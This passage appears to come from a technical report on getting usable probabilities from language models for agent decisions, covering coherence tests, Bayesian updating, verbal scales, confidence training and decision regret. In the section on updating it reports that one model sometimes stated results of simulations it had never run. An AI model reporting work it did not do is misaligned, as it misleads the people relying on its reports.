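DeLLMa assumes that factors are independent, which can greatly understate the chance of several failures at once. Suppose a company's main disk has a 10% chance of failing in the coming year, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both disks fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But if the disks are in the same building, the backup might fail in 60% of the cases where the main disk does, and the probability that both fail is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

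If losing both copies costs 1,000, the expected loss is 10 in the first case, where the failures are independent, and 60 in the second, where they are linked. An off-site copy that costs 30 and prevents the loss is therefore worth buying only in the second case.

Checking the individual forecasts would not reveal the mistake, because each disk has a 10% chance of failing whether or not the failures are independent. Two forecasts of 10% are compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 10%. The relative error also grows as more failures have to coincide. With a third copy that fails 10% of the time, assuming independence gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail. If the first two fail together 6% of the time, and the third fails in 60% of those cases, the probability is 3.6%, or 36 times as high. This matters most for high-stakes choices, since the worst outcomes often require several protections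 to fail together.

A scaffold could prompt the model for the joint probability directly. This avoids assuming independence, but the joint probability must then be consistent with the individual forecasts.

### Tests of the axioms

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported that language models' probability judgments broke the axioms of probability in ways that resembled human errors. Filbry, Melo and Gal point out in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) that this study covered only toy settings with two events.

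Later models do much better on simple cases. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, repeated an experiment in which Americans had judged who would win various states in the 2020 presidential election. They prompted GPT-5 with the demographic profiles of 553 participants and asked it for the same 78 judgments each participant had made. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed almost exactly to 100%. It sometimes rated "A and B" as likelier than one of the two events, which is impossible. People sometimes rated it as likelier than both, but GPT-5 never did. The election results were public long before the test, which may have made it easier to give consistent answers than in a real forecast.

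Smaller systems still give a statement and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1. In the study by Li and colleagues, the sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is A" and "the label is not A" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen, the difference was 0.122 when it stated probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers used its token probabilities. Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

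Jev's errors were smaller when it was confident. When it gave a statement a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%, its average error was 1.8 percentage points. Most decisions could tolerate an error of that size, but it is about 18 times the 0.1% threshold that applies when L is 1,000G.

The most demanding of these tests uses a result that the statistician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. A set of probabilities satisfies the axioms of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets at the corresponding odds that guarantees a profit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the test to 15 models. For 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they gave each model the past 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next return falling within a certain range. They asked each question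 in a new conversation.

In one case, the stated probabilities were 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for one or the other. The first two sum to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points below the stated probability of the combined event. Someone who bet a third of a unit on each of the first two events and a third against the combined event would gain about 0.011 units whatever the stock did. The largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked measures how incoherent the whole set is. At least one of the probabilities has to change by at least that amount to make the set coherent.

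The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, with an average incoherence of 0.2 percentage points. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with 20 points. GPT-OSS-120B ranked ahead of newer and stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, coherence was closely correlated with forecasting accuracy (rank correlation 0.91).

An average inconsistency of 0.2 percentage points is negligible when the threshold is 9.1%, but it is twice as large as a threshold of 0.1%. However, the questions concerned everyday price movements, whose probabilities are mostly well above zero, so they provide little evidence about how consistent the same model would be about rare disasters.

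Andrews and Sarkar also found that GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when asked about joint events. Adding questions about two stocks moving together raised the guaranteed profit by 0.24 points on average. Adding questions cannot lower this measure, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Sets with closer logical links were still less coherent, by 0.10 points for events that linked two stocks and 0.21 points for events that linked two days. A scaffold that asks about joint events directly, instead of assuming independence, will therefore probably get less coherent probabilities, but a loss of 0.2 points is small and worth accepting to avoid an error like the one between 1% and 6%.

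Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the problem, leaving only about as much as rounding would produce. In the separate conversations, 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repeats, so it was not simply answering at random.

Filbry and colleagues found much the same with questions about future political, economic and technological events. They tested three rules: the probabilities of all possibilities sum to 1, two descriptions of one event get the same probability, and an event is at least as likely as any event it includes. Across separate conversations, three models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 3 of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

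The simplest explanation is that when a model can see its earlier answers, it adjusts the later ones to match. This makes the probabilities usable in a formula, but it doesn't make them accurate. If the first answer is badly wrong, the model may adjust the others to fit it.

### Averages of conditional forecasts

Another test concerns forecasts that depend on a fact the model doesn't yet know. By the law of iterated expectation, the probability of an outcome $\theta$ given the evidence $x$ equals the average of its conditional versions:

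$$P(\theta \mid x) = \sum_{j} P(\theta \mid x, z_j)\,P(z_j \mid x)$$

Here the $z_j$ are the possible values of the unknown fact. For example, a model might say that a patient has a 30% chance of heart disease. It might also say that an ECG has a 40% chance of showing a certain abnormality, and that the chance of disease is 60% if the abnormality appears and 20% if it doesn't. These last three figures imply a 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36% chance of disease, which contradicts the stated 30%. If missing the disease is twice as bad as treating a patient unnecessarily, the threshold for treatment is one third, so the patient should be treated at 36% but not at 30%.

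Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran this test on four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. They sampled 200 cases for each problem. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the probability of the condition, the distribution of another patient attribute, and the probability of the condition given each value of that attribute. They repeated the questions five times. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning.

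The researchers divided the gap between the two sides of the equation by the directly stated probability and took the median. They compared the language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method, trained on the true probabilities. The language models' gaps were usually much larger than the random forest's, and no model was consistently the best, so extra reasoning gave GPT-5 no reliable advantage. Success on the other tests, which compare stated beliefs with decisions, did not guarantee success on this one.

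Inconsistent probabilities are a particular problem for an agent that can gather information before it acts. To decide whether a test is worth running, the agent has to predict how each result would change its beliefs. If its current estimate is 30% but its predicted estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, average 36%, the agent expects the test to raise its estimate. An agent that relied on those predictions would move to 36% without running the test.

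### Updating without counting evidence twice

When new evidence does arrive, Bayes' rule gives the revised probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a hypothesis $H$ divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose an agent gives a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to a fault in a database. It then reads an error report that is five times as likely if there is a fault as if there isn't, so the odds become 5 to 9, or about 36%. Later it finds a dashboard that repeats the same report. If the agent treats the dashboard as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by five again and gets 25 to 9, or about 74%. An agent that acts above 50% would now act, even though the dashboard added no information.

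Double counting can also make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose the chance that somebody needs the old files starts at 1%, and an access log is five times as likely if nobody needs them as if somebody does. Counting the log once lowers the chance of harm to about 0.20%, while counting it twice lowers it to about 0.04%. With L at 1,000G, the threshold is 0.1%, so the agent should keep the files, but double counting would lead it to delete them.

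An agent that works through many steps needs some record of what it has learned. Decision theorists use a belief state, the probability of each state given everything observed so far. In Dixon's formulation, the belief $b_t$ changes after a new observation $o$ by the rule

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto Z(o,s') \sum_{s} T(s,s')\, b_t(s)$$

where $T(s,s')$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $Z(o,s')$ is the probability of the observation in state $s'$. The sum carries the old belief forward, $Z$ adjusts it for the evidence, and rescaling makes the total 1. A standard theorem shows that an agent with the right belief state can discard the rest of its history and still choose optimally.

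The theorem assumes that each observation depends only on the current state of the world. A second copy of an old report breaks this assumption because its content depends on the first copy. Storing a precise number does not prevent double counting. If an agent's notes say only that the chance of harm is 0.2%, an agent that finds the access log again at a later step can't tell that the figure already accounts for it. A written summary such as "the files are probably unused" omits both the sources and the number. Listing the sources behind each belief would help, as would keeping the original evidence and recomputing the belief from scratch at every step.

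Filbry and colleagues tested the version in which the model sees the original evidence. In one task, a model had to identify an invented type of protein from up to six experiments. Its prompt gave the starting probabilities, the exact chances of each experimental result and every result so far. In another task, it had to identify an animal through up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The researchers compared its beliefs in this second task with those implied by its own estimates of how well each animal fit each answer.

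Without reasoning, all five models updated poorly. An ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments ended with at least 30 percentage points more probability on the correct answer than they did. With reasoning, three recent models did the calculations for the simpler protein problems almost perfectly, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game.

A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian. So current models can do the mathematics for well-specified problems. But outside the laboratory, an agent isn't given the exact probability of each observation, and two of its sources may be copies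 of each other.

Results are more mixed when the evidence is less tidy. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured how closely models' belief changes followed Bayes' rule in games with many rounds and some hidden information. In early rounds, the models' stated beliefs followed the rule much less closely than their internal beliefs, which the researchers measured separately. Both drifted further from the rule as the games went on, so an agent whose beliefs are sound early in a long run may not have sound beliefs later.

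*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested models on tasks that involved optimising biochemical designs. It compared how far their stated beliefs moved with how much uncertainty the new data removed, two quantities that are equal on average for a rational forecaster. The models' beliefs moved too far, mainly after the first batch of data, which seems to have overwritten most of their earlier beliefs. Later changes were closer to what the data justified. An agent that updates this way could discard a well-founded prior about a rare danger after a few uneventful observations.

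Larger models appear to follow Bayes' rule more closely when they update their beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.91 between this consistency and the logarithm of model size. Training may also improve updating. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe training models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian that learns a user's preferences over several interactions.

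Following Bayes' rule more closely does not always improve results. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for a model to take evidence into account. They compared each resulting belief with the one Bayes' rule would produce from the model's own probabilities, and called the difference the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the model supplied its starting probabilities for four fixed hypotheses and the likelihood of the evidence under each.

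Some methods came close to exact Bayesian updating, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately. If a model overstates how strongly a symptom indicates a disease, multiplying by that number carries the full error into the answer, while a cruder update may reduce it. An external controller that applied Bayes' rule to the model's stated likelihoods would have the same weakness, even if its arithmetic were exact.

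## Probabilities given as words and round numbers

A model's probabilities can be consistent and still too coarse to use. A verbal scale assigns a number to each word in a fixed list of probability words, so it has only as many levels as words, and DeLLMa's has six. Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly reply with a handful of multiples of five, so their numeric answers are coarse too. Token probabilities can supply finer values, but training models to state better numbers has so far improved accuracy much more.

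### How people read probability words

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75% and "almost certainly not" about 7%.

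A fixed scale helps only if readers follow it. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested this with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports define "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Readers disagreed widely about what such words meant, and their estimates tended to be closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they could look the definitions up. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning.

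The average probability that a group of people assigns to an expression varies less than individual people's interpretations do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz's synthesis of 20 human studies, which found that different populations broadly agreed about most expressions. The main exception was "possible", which some people took to mean a probability near zero and others one near 50%.

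### From words to numbers and back

Petridis and colleagues gave 11 such expressions to 19 language models and asked for a number from 0 to 100, ten times for each expression. The models' averages were close to the human ones. The expressions fell in the same order, and the averages matched for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was again at "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

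For most other words, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. A person who reads "side effects are unlikely" may therefore infer a lower risk than the model's number for "unlikely". The gap seemed larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", by an average of 2.1 points, but this difference was at the edge of statistical significance. The models' numbers were also more symmetrical than people's, with "likely" and "unlikely" summing to about 96, compared with 85 for the human averages.

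Asking a model for a reason usually made its answers steadier but also introduced some odd errors. In one reply, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

The probability a word conveys can also depend on the statement it accompanies. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and others, who found that models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement the model rated as true. The effect was much weaker in people. A dictionary that assigns one number to each word can't correct for this.

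A scaffold with a verbal scale also needs the reverse mapping. The model starts with some degree of belief and picks a word, and the programmer's number for that word should match the belief that led to it. Petridis and colleagues tested both directions together. They gave a model a random number from 0 to 100, had it name a fitting phrase, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the phrase meant. The average distance between the first number and the last was as follows for some of the models:

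| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |

GPT-5.4 nano and three other small models had larger average errors than the roughly 25 points a model would get by answering 50 to every question.

A model with a limited vocabulary for probabilities cannot avoid some error. If it returns only $k$ evenly spaced values, each one covers a stretch of $100/k$ points, and the average distance to the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, or $25/k$. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different values, which implies at least 1.7 points of error. Petridis and colleagues attribute the other 2.8 points to inconsistency, though some of that error could arise because probability words are not evenly spaced.

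Even the best result in this test would be poor for a high-stakes choice, where the threshold may be 1% or 0.1%. But the test used only 26 different numbers spread over the whole scale, so it provides little evidence about how well models distinguish very small probabilities in words.

### When rescaling changes the answer

The numbers assigned to verbal probabilities rarely sum to 1 across the possible states, so code usually divides each number by the total. The probability of one state then depends on how finely the list of states splits up the others.

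Suppose a scaffold asks about tomorrow's weather, and its scale gives 0.05 to "very unlikely", 0.60 to "likely" and 0.75 to "very likely". The model rates a severe storm as very unlikely, dry weather as very likely and light rain as likely. The probability of a storm is then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.75+0.60} = 3.6\%$$

Now suppose the programmer splits light rain into rain that starts before noon and rain that starts after noon, and the model rates each of them as likely. The probability of a storm becomes

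$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.75+0.60+0.60} = 2.5\%$$

The storm has not changed, and the model still describes it in the same words. With a decision threshold of 3%, precautions would be warranted under the first list but not the second.

A consistent model would give the two kinds of rain lower ratings. If each received 0.30, the total would still be 1.40 and the storm would stay at 3.6%. But this works only if the scale has a word close to 0.30 and the model adjusts its ratings to the list. As the experiments with Jev and Qwen showed, probabilities for separate labels can sum to more or less than 1, so the programmer can't easily predict the direction of the error.

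Dividing by the total also hides contradictions. Dry weather and light rain exclude each other, so they can't have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.60. A model might also rate all three values of a factor "very unlikely", which probably means that the list omits the most likely value. Dividing by the total would still give each a probability of about 0.33.

A programmer can fix the probability of one important state before calculating the others. If the storm is fixed at 5%, the other states share the remaining 95% in proportion to their ratings, which gives 52.8% for dry weather and 42.2% for light rain. Splitting light rain into two states then changes the other probabilities but leaves the storm at 5%. The accuracy of the result still depends on the number assigned to "very unlikely".

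### Few numbers out of 101

Asking for a number avoids having to translate words into probabilities, but models use few of the numbers available. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions came from three datasets covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies.

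Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the items and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, which it gave on 42.1% of the items, and it was right on 85% of those. Both models overused a single value that overstated their accuracy.

Dai and Wang also tried other scales. Between 71% and 83% of replies were still multiples of five on a scale from 0 to 73. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' answers stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

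Stating confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 worked best. The score used for comparison measures how well confidence separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to what the model's accuracy would allow, with 1 meaning no loss of information. The average over seven models was 0.76 on the usual scale, 0.82 on the 0–20 scale and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 5. The gain is modest, and the 0–20 scale does not help with small probabilities, because its lowest value above zero is 5%.

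Dai and Wang's figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are also inconsistent. They report an AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the model was right on 78% of all items and 79% of the items it rated 100, so its top rating barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Over two thirds of its answers had that rating, so the AUROC could be at most about 0.6.

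Some of these numbers must therefore be wrong. The clustering is credible because other researchers have also found it. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain because it depends on a related measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Why the numbers are round

Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because these are common in training text. To test this, they examined the token probabilities of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B at the point where each model states its confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five held 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability among the most likely tokens. On the 0–20 scale, they held 67.3% and 69.8%.

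This shows that the preference for round numbers is already present in the token probabilities, before a program picks a token. It doesn't explain the preference, because a model that usually writes round numbers must give them high token probabilities, whatever the reason. The researchers also tested only two open models on one dataset and did not measure how often each number appears in the training text.

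Another experiment suggests that frequency can't be the whole explanation. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability that open models give to each whole number when a user asks for a random one. The study compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Multiples of ten, excluding the ends of the range, received 92% to 112% of an even share before tuning and at most 12% after.

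Tuned models avoid round numbers when the user wants a random number but use them heavily when the user wants a confidence, which suggests that they don't use round numbers simply because they are easier to produce. A plausible reason is that models learn how people write in each situation, and people usually state their confidence in round numbers. However, Ansari did not test confidence and used smaller models than Dai and Wang did.

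### Finer values from digit probabilities

When a model states its confidence using only a few values, a user has few useful places to set a cut-off. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B sort texts into categories and state its confidence in each label. The model used at most 12 different values on any of four datasets. It used only eight on the dataset of film-review sentences, which it had to label as positive or negative, and more than half of its replies there gave a confidence of exactly 95.

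Suppose a user of the film-review classifier wants at least 98% accuracy and is willing to pass the cases with the lowest stated confidence to a person. Passing on 23.6% of the cases gives 97.9% accuracy on the rest, just short of the target. The next possible cut-off passes on 39.7% and gives 98.7%. The user can't choose anything in between, because all the cases in the gap have the same stated confidence.

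Merdjanovska and colleagues recover finer values from the token probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it first assigns a probability to every possible tens digit, and then to every possible units digit. Their method averages over both:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose a model writes "95" for two reviews. For the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, which contributes 63 + 24 = 87. The units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which contributes 4, so the averaged confidence is 91. For the second, the tens digit is certain to be 9, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, so the average is 90 + 4 + 1.6 = 95.6. Because the averages differ, a user can set a cut-off between the two reviews.

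The formula is approximate because it uses the units probabilities that the model computes after writing a 9, and these might differ after an 8. If an 8 were always followed by a 5, the exact average for the first review would be 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 85 = 91.3 instead of 91. Calculating the exact average requires running the model again for each possible tens digit. The formula also covers only two-digit numbers, so 100 and the single digits need separate treatment. The single digits matter when the decision threshold is low.

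With this method, Qwen3-32B produced between 630 and 2,227 different values per dataset. On the film reviews, the user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the cases instead of 39.7%. But the values were hardly more accurate. Averaged over the four datasets, AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and expected calibration error fell from 0.235 to 0.234. The method mostly breaks ties between cases and does little to reduce overconfidence.

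Averaging can produce very small probabilities too. If a model asked for a percentage gives 98% of its token probability to "0" and 2% to "5", the average is 0.1%. The 2% describes how often the model would write "5", and a change in the prompt could alter it without any change in the evidence, so the average doesn't mean that the event happens once in a thousand cases. The tests on reviews, product searches and question topics did not check whether such small values match real frequencies.

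Digit averaging also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Without them, a user can ask the model several times and average the stated numbers. In the same tests, averaging four samples separated good from bad labels about as well as digit averaging did, but took roughly four times the compute.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can change the stated numbers themselves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, score each stated confidence by its squared distance from the outcome, where 1 means the answer was right and 0 means it was wrong. A model doesn't commit to one number before it writes, so the training averages this penalty over all the numbers it might write:

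$$\text{average penalty} = \sum_{n=0}^{100} q_n\,(n/100-y)^2$$

Here $q_n$ is the token probability of the number $n$, and $y$ is the outcome. The method needs only a record of which answers were right, so nobody has to decide what confidence the model should have had.

To see what this rewards, let $\eta$ be the true chance that an answer is right. The expected penalty is then

$$\eta(1-\eta) + \sum_{n=0}^{100} q_n\,(n/100-\eta)^2$$

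The model can't change the first term. It minimises the second by putting all its token probability on the number closest to $\eta$. If the true chance is 66.7%, the best reply is always 67.

This optimum loses information at the ends of the scale, where true chances of 0.4% and 0.01% would both lead to a reply of 0. Digit averaging would not recover the difference, because a perfectly trained model would put all its probability on one reply. Using more than 101 levels would solve this in principle, but the training data would need enough rare events for the model to learn the difference.

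The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. The average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen 2.5. These are large improvements, but an average error of 11 to 29 percentage points is still far too large for a decision that depends on a few percent.

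Other researchers instead train models to use words that match their uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and measured what share of the other answers were compatible with each one. They then added a phrase for that share to the answer, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%, and trained the model on the results.

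The training raised the open model OLMo 2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78 on a faithfulness score where 1 means the words match this consistency and 0.5 means they are unrelated to it. Asking the model to express uncertainty gave a score of only 0.58. The training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

The words describe how much the model's own answers agree, not whether they are true, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would learn to call it certain. The scale also handles rare events poorly, since Eikema and colleagues use "impossible" for every probability up to 10%. In the file-deletion example, the word would cover both a risk worth taking and one a hundred times too high.

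### What the activations add

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. Researchers can test this with a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict something from the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that in Gemma 3 27B, activations just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the answer's token probabilities explained only 10%.

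Kumaran and colleagues also copied these activations from a question with a low-confidence answer into one with a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. So the confidence a model states depends on an internal evaluation of the answer, which the model has largely completed before it starts to write the number.

Probes can often extract better probabilities from a model's activations than the model states. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations just before an answer to predict whether the answer was right. They tested two open reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. The probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. For Qwen3-14B on one of the hardest sets, the error was 0.075 for the probe and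 0.661 for the stated confidence.

The advantage is smaller for a model trained to forecast real events. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied such a model with 8 billion parameters. When it stated 93% confidence, its forecasts were right 70% of the time. A probe cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044, but the probe and the stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe may mainly have corrected the scale, which a simple adjustment to the stated numbers might also have done.

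Activations also do not always show whether an answer is right, even when they contain detailed information about the model's confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations before the answer explained much of a model's confidence but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

Xi and colleagues used their probe to train the model's stated confidence, so that a user wouldn't need access to the activations. They sampled the model's own answers, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and trained a model on the edited text. For example, Qwen3-14B had answered, with a confidence of 85, that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The probe's estimate was 66, so the researchers changed 85 to 66, but they left the answer as York even though the correct answer is Glasgow.

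Training on the probe's estimates reduced Qwen3-14B's calibration error from 0.542 to 0.113 on question sets outside the training data. ConfTuner did almost as well, at 0.125, and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But ConfTuner trains only the final number. When its responses also mentioned a confidence in their reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on the probe's estimates.

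Such training can fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how consistent its answers were. The attempt failed under the preregistered plan and succeeded only after later changes.

The probe also misses some errors. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average probability of 67%.

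## Why coarse beliefs cost most when one error is far worse

How much a coarse or mistaken probability matters depends on where the decision threshold lies. If the probability would have to be wrong by 30 percentage points before the choice changed, a word such as "unlikely" is good enough. But if the harm is a thousand times worse than a missed gain, an error of a fraction of a percentage point can turn a small expected profit into a large expected loss. Researchers have hardly tested whether language models can state such small probabilities accurately.

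### The cost of acting on a wrong probability

In the go-or-stop choice, where stopping scores 0 and the decision threshold is $t = G/(G+L)$, the expected utility of going ahead is

$$EU(\text{go}) = (1-p)\,G - p\,L = (G+L)(t-p)$$

Suppose the true probability of harm is $p$, but the agent acts on a stated value $q$. If both lie on the same side of the threshold, the agent does what it would have done with the true value, and it loses nothing. If $q$ is below the threshold and $p$ is above it, the agent goes ahead when it should have stopped. In the opposite case, it stops and misses a gain worth taking. The regret, meaning the expected utility lost by not taking the best action, is therefore

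$$R = \begin{cases}(G+L)\,|p-t| & \text{if } t \text{ lies between } p \text{ and } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The size of the error, $|p-q|$, does not appear in this formula. With G and L both equal to 1, the threshold is 50%. Stating 5% when the truth is 45% is a 40-point error, but it does not lower expected utility. Stating 49% when the truth is 52% is a 3-point error, and it lowers expected utility by 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. If G and L are both a million, the threshold stays at 50% and the same 3-point error lowers expected utility by 40,000.

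A needless stop loses at most G, whereas wrongly going ahead can lose as much as L.

### One phrase for two different risks

In the file-deletion example with G = 1 and L = 1,000, where the threshold is about 0.1%, "very unlikely" could cover both a 2% risk and a 0.05% risk. Deleting has an expected utility of about −19 at 2% and +0.5 at 0.05%, but an agent that receives only the phrase has to treat the two risks alike.

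If the two risks are equally common, always stopping has an average regret of 0.25, and always going ahead has an average regret of 9.5. Stopping is better unless fewer than about 1 in 39 of the "very unlikely" cases carry the 2% risk.

A coarse scale can also make an agent too cautious. If the probability assigned to the lowest phrase is above the threshold, the agent never deletes anything, which is safe but makes it useless for the task. DeLLMa's dictionary would have this effect, since it turns "very unlikely" into at least 7.7%.

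The dangerous case is a scale whose lowest value is zero. If the model states a probability of zero, going ahead has an expected utility of G however large L is, so raising the stakes can never make the agent stop. In a scaffold that used whole-number percentages, like those in the tests by Petridis and colleagues, a model that believed the risk was 0.3% would have to reply 0 or 1. The agent would go ahead with the deletion at any stakes if the reply was 0, but would not if the reply was 1 and L exceeded 99G.

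### Confident answers that are often wrong

At the other end of the scale, a typical decision is whether to answer a question or decline. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −100 and declining 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 99% chance of being right.

Dai and Wang report that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions for which it stated a confidence of 100. A user who took that confidence at face value would expect to earn 1 per answer, but would actually average 0.79 − 0.21 × 100, or about −20. Dai and Wang's figures for this model contradict each other, so the 79% may be wrong, but even at 98% accuracy the user would lose about 1 per answer.

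Whether overconfidence does harm depends on the penalty for errors. When GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence, it was right 85% of the time. If the penalty is 100, 95% confidence is too low to justify answering, so the agent declines and its overconfidence does no harm. If the penalty is 9, the threshold for answering is 90%, so the agent answers and loses 0.5 on average.

A user with enough past results could correct the numbers by reading Gemini's "100" as 79%. This would stop the losses only because the agent would decline every such question. To earn anything, it would have to pick out the answers more than 99% likely to be right, and it can't do that from the stated confidence if more than two thirds of answers have the same value.

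### What an average calibration error leaves out

Expected calibration error counts every case equally, whereas regret may come almost entirely from a few. Suppose an agent faces 10,000 deletions and states a 0.05% risk of harm for each. The figure is right for 9,500 of them, but the other 500 have a 2% risk. The average risk is then 0.1475%, so the calibration error is about 0.1 percentage points, dozens of times smaller than any measured for GPT-4, GPT-5.2 or the other models in the earlier sections. Yet the agent would gain about 4,700 on the 9,500 lower-risk deletions and lose about 9,500 on the other 500.

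The general limit on such losses is too loose to be useful here. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), Hu and Wu measure calibration by the most that any user could gain by correcting the stated probabilities before acting on them. They proved that this gain is at most twice the expected calibration error, as *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) explains. The proof assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, but payoffs in the deletion example run from −1,000 to 1, so the limit is 1,001 times as high. With a calibration error of 0.1 percentage points, it allows a loss of about 2 per decision, twice the payoff of a successful deletion.

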